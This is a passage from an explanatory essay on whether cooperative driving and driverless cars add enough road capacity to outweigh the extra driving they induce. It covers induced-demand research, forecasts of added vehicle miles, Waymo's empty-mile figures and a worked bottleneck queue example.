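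Duranton and Turner also estimated where the extra traffic comes from. They attributed 19% to 29% of it to trucks, 9% to 39% to residents driving more, 5% to 21% to people moving to the city, and at most 10% to traffic from other roads. The upper figures add up to 99% and the lower ones to 33%, so the share from each source is much less certain than the total.

The main criticism, made by Anas (2024) in *“Downs's Law” under the lens of theory*, is that they defined congestion as the amount of driving relative to the length of road, when economists usually define it as delay. The average interstate lane in their data carried 9,361 vehicles a day in 2003, or 390 an hour, about a sixth of capacity, so their measure includes many places and hours with no delay. Extra lanes could shorten the rush hour while daily traffic per lane stayed the same. Anas proves for a series of theoretical models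 that wider roads reduce delay even after travel and population have had time to grow.

The response also seems to vary between cities. Chang, Indra and Maiti's *Does building highways reduce traffic congestion?* (2020) reanalysed the same data and found an elasticity of 1.45 for cities with unusually light traffic for their characteristics and 0.80 for those with unusually heavy traffic. In the second group, 10% more road would bring 8% more driving and leave each lane with about 2% less traffic, which is a small benefit for the cost of the road.

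Shorter gaps between vehicles add capacity, as new lanes do, but they can't open up land for building or shorten routes as a new highway can. They also add useful capacity only when a road is busy. Both differences suggest a smaller total increase in driving than Duranton and Turner found, but the new trips would tend to come when roads are already busy.

### What driverless cars add

CACC attracts trips mainly by making the road faster, since the driver still has to steer and watch the road. A driverless car also makes travel time less of a burden. If a commuter would pay $15 to avoid an hour of driving but only $10 to avoid an hour as a passenger, a 45-minute ride is no worse than a 30-minute drive. Driverless cars can also add traffic by traveling empty. Neither effect requires cars to coordinate, so automation could produce most of the new traffic even though most of the new capacity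 depends on coordination.

*Navigating the Future of Transportation* (2026), by Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly of the University of Texas at Arlington, reviews forecasts of how much traffic automated vehicles will add. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic* that the review combined 195 estimates from 26 articles and found an average increase of 5.95% in vehicle miles. Lopez (2026) reports in *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag* that the increase was about 5.3% for shared cars and 6.9% for others.

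Forecasts vary too widely for the average to be a reliable guide. In an earlier review summarized by Mobility Lab, a team at the Technical University of Vienna expected private automated cars to raise vehicle miles by 15% to 59%. Naz and Mattingly warn that empty trips could as much as double a city's daily driving, according to Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2026).

Riggs (2026), in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, objects that most of the reviewed studies are simulations that assume travel becomes cheaper or less tiresome, so they almost automatically predict more driving. The assumption is reasonable, but the size of the increase depends on how much less people mind the time they spend traveling, and few of the studies use data on how real passengers behave.

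In *Interactions between Climate Policy and Technology-Influenced Travel Behavior*, Auld, Zuniga-Garcia and colleagues (2026) modelled driverless cars with CACC in Austin, Texas, from 2020 to 2040, and let households change where they live and work. In the forecast for 2040, people drive about 9% more than they would without automation, and fuel use is about 13% higher. In this model, the extra driving outweighs any fuel saved by smoother traffic.

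Harb and colleagues studied real people instead of a model. They gave participants a chauffeur to imitate owning a self-driving car, which would also let them travel without driving.

An experiment like this can exaggerate the increase in driving, because people may fit in extra trips while they have a chauffeur. But people don't move house because of a temporary chauffeur, so the experiment also misses the slower changes that Auld and colleagues modelled.

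Traffic could grow faster than capacity if the first owners drive much more than before. If one car owner in five bought a driverless car with CACC and then drove 50% more, total traffic would rise by 10%. These cars would make up 27% of traffic, a share that would raise capacity by only about 7% in Liu and colleagues' simulations of an open highway.

### Empty robotaxis

Robotaxis provide the first large-scale measurements of empty running. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analyses the monthly figures that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported to California's regulator from August 2023 to December 2025. Over about 14 million trips and 86 million miles, the cars carried a passenger for 54% of the distance. This share was 36% in the first month and levelled off at 55% to 57% from mid-2025. At 56%, a robotaxi drives 79 miles empty for every 100 miles with a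 passenger.

Whether robotaxis' empty miles add traffic depends on what the robotaxis replace. Most people who drive their own cars add no empty miles, except when looking for parking. Human-driven ride-hailing cars also run empty for more than 40% of their miles, according to research that Abdelhalim cites, so replacing them with robotaxis might change little.

A July 2026 report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans found a larger difference. Streetsblog NYC (2026) gives its figures as 0.71 empty miles per passenger mile for Waymo in California and 0.49 for ride-hailing in New York. At those rates, Waymo drives 15% more total miles for the same passenger miles. But the two services were measured in different places, and ride-hailing drivers may find their next passenger more quickly in New York. Waymo replied that its empty driving is falling as it uses its fleet more efficiently.

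### A 10% gain met by 6% more driving

Forecasts for the same region can conflict. In *SMU report suggests driverless cars could cut congestion in DFW, concerns remain*, Wood (2026) reports that a Southern Methodist University study suggests driverless cars may reduce congestion in Dallas–Fort Worth. Mattingly told Lopez that more driving would probably make congestion there worse unless policy moved some trips to other times of day.

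Suppose that 80,000 cars a day pass a three-lane bottleneck with a capacity of 7,200 cars per hour. From 7 to 9 a.m., 8,000 cars arrive each hour, and after that the rate falls to 5,000. Coordination then raises capacity by 10%, to 7,920 cars per hour, and traffic grows by 6%, or 4,800 cars a day. The table shows the morning queue for different timings of the new trips, without any capacity drop.

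| New trips | Arrivals per hour, 7 to 9 a.m. | Longest queue (cars) | Total delay (vehicle-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the capacity gain | 8,000 | 1,600 | 2,180 |
| None, or all outside the peak | 8,000 | 160 | 165 |
| Spread like existing traffic | 8,480 | 1,120 | 1,360 |
| Half of them in the peak | 9,200 | 2,560 | 3,760 |

Without new trips, delay would drop by 92%. If driving increases by 6% and the new trips are timed like existing ones, a fifth of them fall in the peak and delay drops by 38%. If just under a third fall in the peak, delay doesn't drop at all. The same increase in driving could therefore leave almost no queue or one much longer than before, depending on how many of the new trips fall in the peak.

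The effect of empty trips on congestion also depends on their direction. Robotaxis drive farther between passengers in rush hour because most commuters are going the same way (Fortune, 2024). A car that takes someone into the city in the morning and returns empty to the suburbs may double its mileage, but the return trip uses the side of the highway with spare capacity. An empty car heading downtown to pick someone up at that hour adds to the congestion. New trips also add traffic at the exits, where the ability to follow closely at 65 mph doesn't help more cars get through the traffic lights at the end of the ramp.

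### The value of the extra trips

Some economists argue that people make extra trips because they want to, so a road that fills up again can still have benefited them. They measure this benefit by consumer surplus, the difference between what a trip is worth to people and the time and money they spend on it.

If 10,000 drivers make the 30-minute trip described earlier and nobody else joins them, the extra capacity saves each of them 6 minutes, or 1,000 hours in total. If 600 new drivers join them and the trip settles at 27 minutes, the original drivers save 500 hours. The new drivers gain about 1.5 minutes each on average, or 15 hours in total, because some would have come at almost 30 minutes and others only at 27. Induced travel therefore roughly halves the benefit, and very little of what remains goes to the new drivers.

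If new drivers like these brought the trip back to 30 minutes, consumer surplus would not rise. The reply is therefore weakest where Duranton and Turner's law holds exactly. Garcia-López, Gómez-Hernández and Sanchis-Guarner (2024), in *Highway traffic in Britain*, argue that drivers still benefit. In British data from 2001 to 2020, they found that population and employment grew proportionally less than road capacity, which in their model means that driving did not become more costly. But they infer this from theory, and their estimates show traffic growing faster than road capacity, which would normally slow traffic. They also cite Dutch research that found substantial time savings on widened roads despite strong traffic growth.

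Driverless cars strengthen the reply in one way, because some of the new trips would be very valuable to the people making them. A blind person who can now travel alone gains far more than 1.5 minutes. Naz and Mattingly count vehicle miles, so that trip counts the same as an empty one. Anas measures delay, which includes only the trip's effect on other people. Consumer surplus includes the passenger's gain, but pollution and crashes have to be added separately.

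Congestion normally limits itself because drivers stay away when the road gets too slow, but this check is weaker for empty cars because nobody inside is losing time. On the busy road in the game-theory example, one more car delayed the other drivers by a total of 10 minutes, worth $2.50 at $15 an hour. An owner who saves $2 by sending the car home instead of paying to park will do so, even though everyone together is 50 cents worse off. If parking cost $20, the same empty trip would be worth the delay. A $2.50 toll would stop the first trip and allow the second, which a limit on total mileage could not reliably do.
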